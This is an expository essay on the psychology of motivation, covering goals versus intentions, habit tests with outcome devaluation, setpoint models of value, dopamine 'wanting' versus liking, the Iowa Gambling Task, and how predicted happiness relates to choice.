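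A person can be halfway to a goal, but not halfway to a preference. When Ana is moving into her flat, she can count the boxes at noon to check her progress. Some goals, such as keeping a plant alive, are never finished, but they still describe a state to check against. A goal is also narrower than a total preference, which takes into account everything that matters to the person. Ana's goal is a furnished flat, and it doesn't cover the weather or the strain on her back. Goals also help people plan. Ana works backwards from the furnished flat to the van she needs, and from the van to the phone call she has to make on Thursday.

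Wishing takes no effort, so someone can wish for twenty years that she spoke Italian and never open a textbook. People can even wish for what they know to be impossible, such as immortality, Aristotle's example in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The wish to speak Italian becomes a goal when it starts to affect what she does with her evenings, and there may be no exact moment when this happens.

Intentions are closer to goals. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman described an intention as a settled part of a plan that constrains later deliberation. Once Ana has settled on Saturday's move, she has to work out how to get there. If someone invites her to lunch in another city, she rules it out because it conflicts with her plan, without weighing it against the move. She will also resist reconsidering the move unless something important changes.

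Bratman used an example with two video games to show that a person can aim at something without intending it. A player tries to hit a target in each game, one with each hand. He knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but hitting either would win a prize, so trying for both is sensible. If he intended to hit each target, his plans would be inconsistent with his belief that he cannot hit both. Bratman concluded that the player does not intend to hit either target, even though he is trying to hit each one. Psychologists usually ignore this distinction. When they speak of a goal that someone has selected and is now pursuing, they mostly mean something as stable as an intention.

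### Means and final ends

Ana phones the hire company to get a van, and she wants the van so that she can move the furniture. If she keeps asking what each thing is for, she should eventually reach something she wants for its own sake, which philosophers call a final end.

Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, explains the distinction between means and ends using two kinds of information that a decision-maker needs. The first is a set of beliefs about what leads to what, such as that opening the fridge will produce a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The second is the reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, perhaps 10 for the chocolate and 0 for the open fridge. Opening the fridge is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 as a means and 0 as an end. An activity can be both a means and an end, as when someone runs because she enjoys it and because it keeps her healthy.

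Rigoli avoids the word "goal" for outcomes valued in themselves. A volunteer in a psychology experiment may have the goal of reading words while ignoring the colours they are printed in, but she may not care about reading them and perhaps wants only to feel capable or to please the experimenter. A person can therefore concentrate hard on a goal that she doesn't value in itself.

A person can also come to want a goal more than the ends it was supposed to serve. Holton and her colleagues take an example about sport from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People may play football for exercise and company, but during the match they want to win. They can decide where to run much more easily by aiming at the other side's net than by aiming at friendship. Wanting to win also explains how someone can injure a friend in a casual match.

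Final ends are often too vague to guide action by themselves. If Ana wants to be a good friend, she still has to decide what that involves on Saturday. In "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975), David Wiggins argued that much practical thinking involves working out what would count as achieving an end before looking for a way to achieve it.

### Telling a goal from a habit

Ana might also turn up because she always does what this colleague asks, without thinking about where the furniture ends up. A standard laboratory test for this is outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed with rats. It has three steps.

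1. The experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, they make the pellets less desirable. They let the rat eat as many as it wants, or give it pellets together with lithium chloride, which makes it sick.
3. They return the rat to the lever and count its presses. This time no pellets arrive.

Researchers withhold the pellets because the rat could otherwise stop pressing after tasting one at the lever and finding it unpleasant. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that the lever produces pellets, and that pellets are no longer worth having. If it presses less, it has apparently combined them, so its pressing depended on the outcome. If the sight of the lever simply triggers pressing, the rat will keep pressing. Moderately trained rats press less after devaluation, while extensively trained rats have been found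 to persist, which researchers call a habit.

However, a rat can fail this test for other reasons. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine, who trained hungry rats and then fed some of them before the test. The fed rats pressed the lever as often as the hungry ones, but when Balleine made it deliver food again, they stopped after a few trials. They had eaten this food only when hungry, so they had not yet learned that it was worth little to them when full. Long training also does not reliably produce habits, even in animals. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a 2019 review, many studies found that actions remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training.

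Habits seem familiar in people. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) borrow the example of a professor who walks to the doorway he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. But experimenters have had great difficulty producing new habits in volunteers. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing for it.

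de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported that this was the only published demonstration in humans that longer training produced habits, and described five failed attempts of their own. Two of these used Tricomi's task. In another, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist. Some had two training trials with each signal, others 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. In none of the five experiments did longer training make people more likely to persist with a pointless response.

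Two later teams also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. Most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack after only one day of training, and the teams suggested that the task creates habits too quickly for more practice to make much difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer another explanation. Participants who have eaten too many crisps know they won't have to eat the ones they earn, so they may be saving them for later or pressing keys out of boredom. The researchers therefore used money, and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, the length of training again had no effect, and most students stopped responding for the outcome that now cost them money. Those who kept responding were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

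This explanation seems better than the idea that habits form instantly, since a habit that reaches full strength in one session would hardly depend on repetition. It also fits further tests reported in *Kicking the habit* (2018), in which people whose behaviour looked habitual turned out to know about outcomes that could have been guiding it. The other standard test for habits reverses the arrangement, so that responding prevents a reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this test is no better at detecting habits.

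Habits are easier to detect when people have little opportunity to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly, but followed their goals when they had longer to prepare. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits* (2022), van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues found that people also made more habitual slips when they had to keep other information in mind. So people probably do have such habits but can usually override them. Ana has helped this colleague twenty times, but that is weak evidence that she would turn up if he no longer needed her.

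### The goal of choosing the worst

Goals also affect how people evaluate their options. Earlier experiments found that people choose faster when all the options are attractive, and many researchers attributed this to the prospect of reward. But participants in those experiments were nearly always trying to choose the best option, so the most rewarding item was also the one that best served their goal.

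In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated goal congruency from reward value by sometimes asking people to choose the worst option. Participants first rated how much they would like to have various consumer products. They then saw sets of four and picked the one they liked most in some blocks and least in others. The first study had 30 participants, who made 120 choices each, and the second had another 30, who made 144 choices each in a brain scanner.

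People chose faster from attractive sets when looking for the best item, and faster from unattractive sets, by about as much, when looking for the worst. Once the researchers accounted for how well the options suited the instruction, a set's attractiveness had no detectable effect on speed. The choices in both studies were hypothetical, but the result held in a follow-up in which people received one of the products. It also held for people who only ever chose the worst item.

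The brain scans were more mixed. The researchers looked at the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two regions that earlier studies had linked to reward. Activity there increased with how much better the chosen item suited the instruction than the rejected items did, but not with how much more rewarding it was. However, activity also increased with the attractiveness of the whole set, whatever the instruction. People's ratings of how much they liked the sets also depended on the products, not the instruction.

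The participants' preferences stayed the same, but the goal changed which products they looked for and how quickly they found them. Anyone who recorded only the choices in the "worst" blocks, and assumed that people choose what they like, would get the participants' preferences backwards. But the experiment doesn't show that goals replace feelings in the brain. Frömer and colleagues point out that looking at a set of attractive things and making an easy decision with confidence are both pleasant, so both brain signals might partly reflect how people felt.

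### Value as distance from a desired state

In that experiment, the goal determined which products were worth picking. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield proposed that value arises this way more generally. Models of learning usually assume that rewards come from outside, like points in a video game. Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns these rewards, so an animal must work out for itself how good an apple is. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that it compares its present internal state with a desired one, the setpoint, and that anything that brings it closer to the setpoint has positive value.

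Suppose an animal has a food level of 7 and a water level of 4, and the setpoint for each is 10. It is 3 units short of food and 6 short of water. One version of the model combines these gaps as if they were the sides of a right-angled triangle:

distance = √(food gap² + water gap²) = √(3² + 6²) = 6.71

The value of an offer is the distance before it minus the distance after it.

| Offer | Food and water afterwards | Remaining distance | Value |
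|---|---|---|---|
| Two units of food | 9 and 4 | 6.08 | 0.63 |
| One unit of each | 8 and 5 | 5.39 | 1.32 |
| Two units of water | 7 and 6 | 5.00 | 1.71 |

The animal takes the water because that is what it lacks most. The next two units it drinks are worth 1.39, and the two after that only 0.61. Its water level is then at the setpoint of 10, so drinking more would have negative value. Economists usually assume that each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Here that follows from the geometry, as long as the animal has another need that water cannot meet. A mixture can also be worth more than an equal amount of one thing. If food and water both start at 4, one unit of each is worth 1.41, whereas two units of either alone are worth 1.27.

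These results depend on how the model combines the gaps. If it adds them, any two units are worth 2 and the animal doesn't care which it gets. If only the largest gap counts, two units of food are worth nothing to the thirsty animal. Juechems and Summerfield treat the rule for combining gaps as adjustable, and suggest that at one extreme a single goal, such as getting a drug, could dominate all others.

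The model of hunger and thirst can be extended to goals that people learn, with possible setpoints for financial stability, moral worth or professional status. A student who wants to become a lawyer can choose that goal without comparing every possible future, then do whatever brings her closer to it, such as studying for an exam when her friends are going out.

The evidence for the extension is thinner. In one experiment by Juechems and colleagues, volunteers collected lions and elephants for a virtual zoo and were paid according to how many they had of the scarcer kind. Their choices depended about equally on how many animals each offer contained and on which kind they were short of. But the payment rule rewarded them for keeping the numbers equal, so this result is unsurprising. Juechems and Summerfield also cite a 1997 finding that New York taxi drivers tend to stop once they have earned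 a target amount, even on busy days. Henry Farber later analysed far more taxi trips and found that drivers mostly work longer when they can earn more.

The model also cannot easily explain behaviour driven by enjoyment. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that some behaviour comes from liking alone, as when someone who is full takes another bite of dessert.

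### Why people stick with goals

People are slow to drop a goal when something better comes along, which suggests that a goal is more than a summary of what they currently value. A familiar explanation is the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist because they hate to waste what they have already invested. But Holton and colleagues describe an experiment by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz in which adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later, and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who learned this afterwards tended to stay with their first choice, although they had not yet invested anything in it.

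Holton and colleagues suggest several ways this stubbornness could be useful. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore every other recipe for the rest of the day, and her housemate can pick up the pasta on his way home. The decision may also protect her from temptation, since she might walk past a takeaway without noticing it. A goal can also supply motivation where there was none. A child may spend half an hour building a tower, get very upset if anyone interferes, and then knock it down as soon as the last block is on.

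This persistence is selective. In an experiment published by Holton and others in 2024, participants worked towards one goal while receiving information about the value of that goal and its alternatives. As they progressed, they increasingly ignored improvements in the alternatives but still responded when their own goal lost value. People also often keep a goal fixed while changing how they pursue it. If the nearest shop has no lasagne sheets, they may drive to another before they consider making curry.

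These findings show that setting a goal can change what a person does later without any new information about the options. They don't show that a particular act of persistence was sensible. People in these laboratory tasks usually did worse when they persisted, and the proposed benefits come mostly from arguments about life outside the laboratory.

Randall O'Reilly argued in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020) that people evaluate goals differently before and after they start on them. (He is not the O'Reilly who wrote with Holton.) Because giving up is unpleasant, people have reason to be cautious about which goals they take on, and this may be why they put off their taxes and then find them less awful than expected. If so, how much someone says a goal is worth to her could depend on whether she has already started on it.

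### Where goals come from

The distance model needs a setpoint to assign value. The body supplies one for water, but nobody is born with a setpoint for being a lawyer. Juechems and Summerfield recognise that if value is progress towards a goal, it would be circular to say that people choose goals for their value. They mention reasoning from simpler needs and the influence of friends and advertising as possible sources of goals, but admit that they do not know where goals come from. Other researchers trace goals back to feelings.

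According to Rigoli, people begin with some innate ends, such as food, company and the satisfaction of curiosity, and learn others, sometimes by association. Outcome devaluation can also help distinguish these learned ends from means. John Parkinson and colleagues showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water, and later made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. If they had wanted the cue only as a sign that sugar water was coming, they should have stopped, so they had apparently come to want it for itself.

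Rigoli's other route is imitation, in which someone adopts the ends she sees another person pursue. It is less clear how people acquire abstract ends by either route. Rigoli suggests that if others praise a person for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying her parents, she might infer that she values respecting tradition, and then pursue it in new situations. He stresses that no one has tested this.

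Association does little to explain why people invent goals. In 2009 Terry Burrows set a record by cleaning three office windows in 9.14 seconds, an example that Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, takes from the *Guinness Book of World Records*. Gershman proposes that people select goals by a further standard of their own, which he calls a subjective function. His main candidate is expected prediction error, or roughly how much better than expected the pursuit of a goal will turn out:

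attraction of a goal = its actual value − the person's current estimate of its value

Suppose Ana can already swim across the lake. The value of trying is 0.95 and she estimates it correctly, so the attraction is 0. An impossible goal also scores 0 if she knows it is impossible. Learning to dive might have a value of 0.8 while she estimates it at 0.3, so its attraction is 0.5, the difference between the two. She would choose diving and lose interest once she had mastered it. Someone who maximised value alone would keep swimming across the lake, because 0.95 is higher than 0.8.

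Children at play behave somewhat like this. In experiments by Chu and Schulz, most children who were told to fetch a pencil from a wall took one within easy reach, but those invited to make a game of it tended to choose pencils they had to jump for. The proposal seems to require Ana to know in advance how wrong her estimate is, and if she knew that, she could simply correct it. Gershman avoids this problem by holding the estimate fixed, or nearly fixed, during the calculation. He also says that the proposal is not yet a complete algorithm. It explains learning to dive better than it explains helping with a twentieth house move, which is unlikely to bring any pleasant surprises. Gershman allows a mixed version in which value also counts, and that would give Ana some reason to go.

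### When goals conflict

Suppose that at four o'clock the sofa is still on the pavement, and Ana remembers that she also wanted to finish a job application by five. She can't do both. Each goal gives her a way to measure progress, but neither specifies how much progress on one is worth giving up for progress on the other. This is a serious problem for describing all motivation as the pursuit of goals, because Ana seems to need a ranking as well.

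Appealing to a higher goal may not resolve the conflict between Ana's goals. Perhaps both serve her aim of having a good life, and she should do whatever serves it better. But judging what serves it better already requires a comparison, and if her higher goals include both friendship and a career, those can conflict in the same way.

The distance model handles conflict by combining all the gaps into one number. That number ranks every combination of food and water, so its negative is a utility function. The ranking depends on the scale used for each need. In the example above, the thirsty animal preferred water. If we count food in units half the size, its food gap becomes 6 instead of 3, and the same portion of food closes 4 of those units. The food is now worth 2.16 and the water 1.27, so the animal should eat. Facts about the body might settle the right scale for hunger and thirst, but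 it is much less clear what would settle it for moral worth and financial stability.

O'Reilly divides a goal into a desired outcome, a plan for getting it, and an "integrated utility" that weighs the outcome against the plan's drawbacks. In one of his models, a simulated rat that lacks both water and vitamins settles on the target that best fits all these considerations together.

A defender of goals can reply that people often avoid ranking them. Herbert Simon argued that people commonly look for an option that is good enough on every count and stop when they find one. Ana might ask for a later deadline, or get a neighbour to take the other end of the sofa. She might also carry on with the sofa because she has already started, as the research on persistence would suggest. That would end the conflict without any comparison, but she could still wonder afterwards whether she had done the right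 thing. To answer that, she would have to judge whether the sofa mattered more than the application, though she wouldn't need a complete ranking of everything she cares about, or any ranking that existed before four o'clock.

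## Affect: emotions, pleasure and craving

Feelings might give Ana a way to compare the sofa with the job application. Neglecting either would make her feel bad, but if neglecting one would make her feel worse, she could deal with that one first. The psychologist Ellen Peters has suggested that affect serves as a common currency for such judgements. Pfister and Böhm (2008), in *The multiplicity of emotions*, doubt that a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant can do this for every emotion. Part of the difficulty is that "affect" covers several different things.

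The simplest kind of affect is core affect, the psychologist James Russell's term for how good or bad, and how lively or sluggish, a person feels at a given moment. By four o'clock Ana is tired and a little low, though not necessarily about anything. A mood is a similar state that lasts for hours or days and is also not about anything in particular. An emotion, such as Ana's guilt about her colleague, is about something, and it usually combines a judgement, a feeling and an urge to act. Pleasure is different again, since it can be part of an emotion such as joy but can also come from cold water on a hot day.

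Not all emotions are simply pleasant or unpleasant. Pfister and Böhm point out that an angry person may dislike the situation and still enjoy feeling strong and putting someone in his place, and that people pay to be frightened at the cinema. They instead classify emotions by their role in decisions. Joy and dislike provide information about how good or bad an outcome would be, while fear and disgust make fast reactions possible. Regret and envy draw attention to particular features of a situation. Guilt, love and anger help people stick to their decisions, especially in dealings with others. Under this classification, Ana's guilt keeps her to Saturday's plan when the weather turns out fine, and it may give her very little information about how pleasant the day will be.

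### Where a feeling can enter a choice

On Friday night Ana may predict that she would feel guilty at the lake. This anticipated emotion is a belief, because she can make the prediction while feeling little. When her friend phones on Saturday morning, she may feel a pang at the thought of cancelling. George Loewenstein and Jennifer Lerner, whose scheme Pfister and Böhm describe, call this feeling anticipatory, or integral, because the decision itself causes it. If Ana is still cross about an argument with her sister at breakfast, that is an incidental emotion, which could affect her answer although it is unrelated to the decision. Her feelings on Saturday evening may differ from her prediction.

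Evidence about one of these feelings is often poor evidence about another. If a film makes people sad and changes what they will pay for a pen, that is evidence about incidental emotion. It doesn't show that people buy pens to cheer themselves up, or that buying one would cheer them up.

### Wanting something without liking it

People mostly want what they enjoy, and for a long time researchers saw no need to distinguish wanting from enjoying. In the 1980s the leading theory was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge believed this too, until his experiments with rats contradicted it.

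Berridge measured pleasure by animals' facial expressions rather than by how hard they work for a reward. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews what happened to these expressions, and to the pursuit of rewards, when experimenters interfered with the brain.

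| What the experimenters did | Pursuit | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Removed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum | The rats never ate, drank or sought any reward of their own accord | Normal reactions to a sweet solution in the mouth |
| Stimulated the dopamine system | The rats sought or ate more food | No increase |
| Stimulated the amygdala when rats met an electrified rod | The rats kept touching the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it | The shocks remained unpleasant |

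Stimulating the dopamine system makes rats pursue food more without making them like it more. If rats without dopamine were simply unable to get to the food, that could explain the first result but not this one. Rats without dopamine could also still learn to dislike a taste, and they gaped at something sweet after training that gave them an aversion to it.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine makes rewards, and the sights and smells associated with them, attractive and hard to ignore. They call this "wanting", in quotation marks. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes their explanation that they use the marks because this state, unlike ordinary wanting, need not involve a conscious goal. Suppose Ana gave up smoking two years ago and a neighbour lights a cigarette on the stairs. She may feel a strong pull towards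 the cigarette even though she expects no great pleasure from smoking, prefers not to smoke, and has no plan to get a cigarette.

Their theory of addiction, first published in 1993, builds on this. In susceptible people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to drugs and to anything associated with them, and the change can last for years. "Wanting" therefore grows while liking stays the same or declines. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, sometimes without expecting to enjoy the drug much.

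Some of the human evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. Patients give normal ratings of how much they like sugar and milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them. Some medicines for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45 per cent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which in some cases lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or sex. Others crave far more medication than their doctors prescribe, though they do not necessarily like it more than other patients do.

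There is also evidence from people who use drugs. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In an experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

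"Wanting" also complicates the laboratory test for habits. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer values might be acting out of habit, or the lever might still trigger "wanting". Robinson and Berridge criticise habit researchers for treating all such persistence as habit. They add that people with addictions often have to find money and a new dealer, which takes planning.

Robinson and Berridge themselves say that most researchers now accept that dopamine drives "wanting" rather than pleasure. Explanations of addiction are more disputed. George Koob and others argue that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape distress, and that their dopamine function is too low rather than overreactive. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, published in August 2026, calls Robinson and Berridge's 1993 theory useful but incomplete because it neglects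 the frustration people face when trying to get drugs. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people use drugs for other reasons and never become compulsive users. Even if their theory of addiction needs additions, the rat experiments in the table still show that pursuing something and liking it can each occur without the other.

### Gut feelings and the Iowa Gambling Task

Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis gives feelings a more helpful role. When an action turns out badly, the brain stores an association between that kind of situation and the bodily state that followed. When a similar situation comes up, the bodily state, or a simulation of it in the brain, marks that action as a bad option. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, describes this as the scientific version of a "gut feeling". Ana's stomach might tighten at the thought of cancelling, before she has considered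 any of the consequences.

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game. Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives these payoffs for every ten cards from a deck.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
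| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, kept preferring decks A and B. Such patients have normal intelligence and memory but make poor decisions in daily life. The researchers also measured tiny changes in sweating. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, the patients' skin reacted when they won or lost, but they did not develop a reaction before choosing that differed between good and bad decks.

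In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players began to react in this way, and to avoid the bad decks, before they could explain why those decks were bad. But the two questions they asked players, which *Emotion-based learning* quotes, were broad. Players were asked to say everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it, so someone could know that deck B was bad without mentioning it.

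Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game in 2004 with more specific questions, asking players to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify their choices, and players' reports often reflected better knowledge of the decks than their choices did. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, questioned players after every ten cards while recording their skin responses. They also found that learning followed knowledge, and that it did not depend on different skin responses to good and bad decks.

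*Performance Under Stress*, an eye-tracking study from 2018, points out that repeatedly asking people to assess the decks may make them think harder than they otherwise would. Defenders of the hypothesis also reply, according to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, that somatic markers need not be unconscious or replace reasoning. This is fair, but it gives up what made the 1997 result so striking. If players already know that deck B loses money, their sweating could result from this knowledge and contribute nothing to the choice.

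The patients' results have another explanation. A player who draws eight cards from deck B is $800 ahead, compared with $400 from deck D, before hitting the big loss. Players therefore have to abandon a preference that the early cards gave them good reason to form. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked better at the start, and patients with the same kind of brain damage then played about as well as healthy people. The patients may do badly in the original game because they have trouble changing course, whether or not they lack warning feelings.

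### Quick judgements and leftover moods

People may also judge an option by how they feel about it instead of assessing it, a mental shortcut that Paul Slovic and his colleagues call the affect heuristic. Someone who feels good about natural gas judges its benefits to be high and its risks low, although risky things are often beneficial. In an experiment from 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Those who read that its benefits were high tended to judge its risks lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. In another experiment, people under time pressure linked high benefit with low risk more strongly.

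Emir Efendić, Gilad Feldman and colleagues later repeated the information experiment with much larger samples. They found the same negative relation between judged risk and judged benefit, though telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. The relation is therefore fairly secure, but its cause is less certain, because people who assume that good features go together would give similar answers without feeling anything.

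Experiments on incidental emotion vary people's feelings while keeping the options the same. In 2004 Lerner, Loewenstein and Deborah Small showed people a sad, disgusting or neutral film clip, then gave some of them a set of highlighter pens and asked what they would sell it for. Others chose between the set and various sums of money. Disgusted people valued the pens less whether or not they owned them, as though they wanted to get rid of what they had and take in nothing new. Sad owners would sell for less, but sad people without the pens would give up more money to get them. The researchers suggested that sadness makes people want to change their circumstances, whether by selling the pens or by acquiring them.

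In a 2008 follow-up by Cynthia Cryder, Lerner and others, sad participants offered $2.11 on average for a water bottle, compared with $0.56 for the other participants. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had only 33 participants and several of the best-known results on sadness and spending come from the same circle of researchers.

Larger studies have mostly failed to support an older finding that moods with unrelated causes affect how people judge their lives. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people interviewed by telephone were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days, unless the interviewer first drew attention to the weather. This suggested that people consult their mood when judging their lives and correct for it once they notice that its cause is irrelevant. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless analyzed answers from more than a million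 Americans and found no reliable effect of the day's weather on life satisfaction. In 2017 Lucas and other colleagues ran nine experiments on mood and life satisfaction, and the effects were mostly small or absent. So it would be unwise to assume that Ana's row with her sister has much influence on whether she goes to the lake.

### Acting from a feeling or to change one

Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues argued in *How Emotion Shapes Behavior* (2007) that a full conscious emotion usually arrives too slowly to control what a person is doing. This challenged the common view that emotions cause behaviour directly, as when fear makes someone run. They argued that emotions mainly make people think about what has just happened and learn from it. If Ana once let a friend down and felt terrible, she is now likely to foresee the guilt and avoid it, so she may keep her promises for years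 without feeling guilty. Baumeister and colleagues thought that quick, automatic flashes of good or bad feeling, unlike full emotions, could guide behaviour directly.

Some of their best evidence came from a 1984 experiment in which Gloria Manucia, Donald Baumann and Robert Cialdini put people in a sad, happy or neutral mood and gave them a harmless pill, similar to the one in Ana's case. They told some of them that the pill would keep their mood from changing for a while. Sad people were more helpful than neutral ones only if they thought their mood could still change, which suggests that they helped in order to feel better. Happy people were more helpful whatever they believed about the pill, so good moods apparently had a more direct effect. In later experiments, people who thought their mood couldn't change were less aggressive when angry and ate fewer fattening snacks when upset.

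In 2016 Nathan DeWall, Baumeister and two colleagues reviewed published tests of whether emotion explained an effect on behaviour or judgement. Emotions that people felt at the time seldom explained the effect, whereas anticipated emotions usually did. This favours the 2007 theory, but a questionnaire can easily miss a brief feeling, and a person who says she would feel awful if she cancelled may partly be reporting that she has already decided to go. Heather Lench and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of 687 studies found that making people happy, sad, angry or anxious led to differences in judgement and behaviour. That is compatible with either view, because people might act differently to keep or change those moods.

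The research on dopamine suggests that anticipated feelings cannot explain all behaviour. The rats had every reason to expect pain from the electrified rod, but they went back to it anyway. This does not refute Baumeister and colleagues, because "wanting" is not a full emotion, but it is a motivational state that drives behaviour without the prospect of feeling better. Even where anticipated feelings do guide people, that does not establish the much larger claim that affect is the only value that ever drives action.

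### Decision utility and experienced utility

People who always chose what they expected to feel best would still choose badly if their expectations were wrong. To separate an outcome's influence on choice from how it actually feels, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished decision utility from experienced utility in 1997. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a choice, which is close to what economists now mean by utility. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens. They proposed measuring experienced utility by recording how a person feels from moment to moment and adding up these measurements over time.

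Suppose someone's pain is 8 out of 10 for 60 seconds, which gives a total of 480. If the pain then drops to 5 for another 30 seconds before it stops, the total rises to 630, so the longer episode is worse by this measure. In 1993, Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues tested people's choices in a similar case. They asked 32 students to hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one.

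Kahneman's explanation was that people remember an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and neglect how long it lasted. The students may have chosen what they remembered as less bad. If so, they were trying to feel better and failed. But calling this a failure assumes that an experience should be judged by adding up its moments. That standard is contestable, since a person might reasonably care about how an experience ends.

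People also misjudge feelings they have not yet had. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused a permanent post. They expected a large difference, but those who had already been through the decision reported a much smaller one. The researchers suggested that people overlook how well they adjust to bad news. Linda Levine, Lench and colleagues objected in 2012 that such studies often ask people how they will feel about an event, and later ask how they feel in general. When the questions matched, people predicted the strength of their feelings much more accurately. Gilbert and Wilson disputed this, but the objection matters for Ana, who may be right that she will feel guilty whenever she thinks of her colleague but wrong about how often she will think of him at the lake.

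### Choosing against one's own predictions

Errors of prediction cannot explain why someone would choose an option that she expects to make her less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people do this by presenting pairs of options to 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults by telephone and 633 Cornell University students. One pair was a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours' sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with six hours' sleep. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

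On average, the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. The table gives results for some of the pairs. The student figures leave out anyone who expected to be equally happy either way.

| First or second option | Participants | Same answer to both questions | Chose the first, happier with the second | Chose the second, happier with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | Students | 95% | 2% | 3% |
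| Sleep or income | Telephone sample | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| Sleep or income | Denver patients | 87% | 1% | 12% |
| Concert or duty | Denver patients | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Education or social life | Students | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Interest or career | Students | 62% | 3% | 35% |

In most pairs, the disagreements between choice and predicted happiness ran mainly one way, which suggests they were not only slips. Slips should run about equally in both directions, as the disagreements did for the apple and the orange. More than a third of the students who expected a difference would take the practical career although they thought they would be happier following their interests. Whenever one option offered more money, people chose it more often than they predicted it would make them happier. In the pair most like Ana's Saturday, surprisingly, more people would go to the concert while expecting to be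 happier doing their duty than the other way round.

The Cornell students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. Their own predicted happiness explained 38 per cent of the variation in how strongly they favoured one option, the other eleven aspects alone explained 21 per cent, and all twelve together explained 41 per cent. After happiness, the most influential aspects were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status. Happiness mattered least in the sort of decisions students had described as important. In the choice between interest and career, it explained 24 per cent of the variation, and the other aspects added 13 percentage points.

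These gaps might be mistakes. Christopher Hsee and others, whom Benjamin and colleagues cite, argue that people give too much weight to things that sound rational, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel. But when Benjamin and colleagues asked the Cornell students about any such mismatches, only 7 per cent said theirs had been a mistake and 23 per cent thought they would regret them. Lack of self-control also seems not to fully explain the gaps. The researchers asked some participants which option they would want themselves to choose, and the main conclusions stayed the same when these answers replaced the predicted choices.

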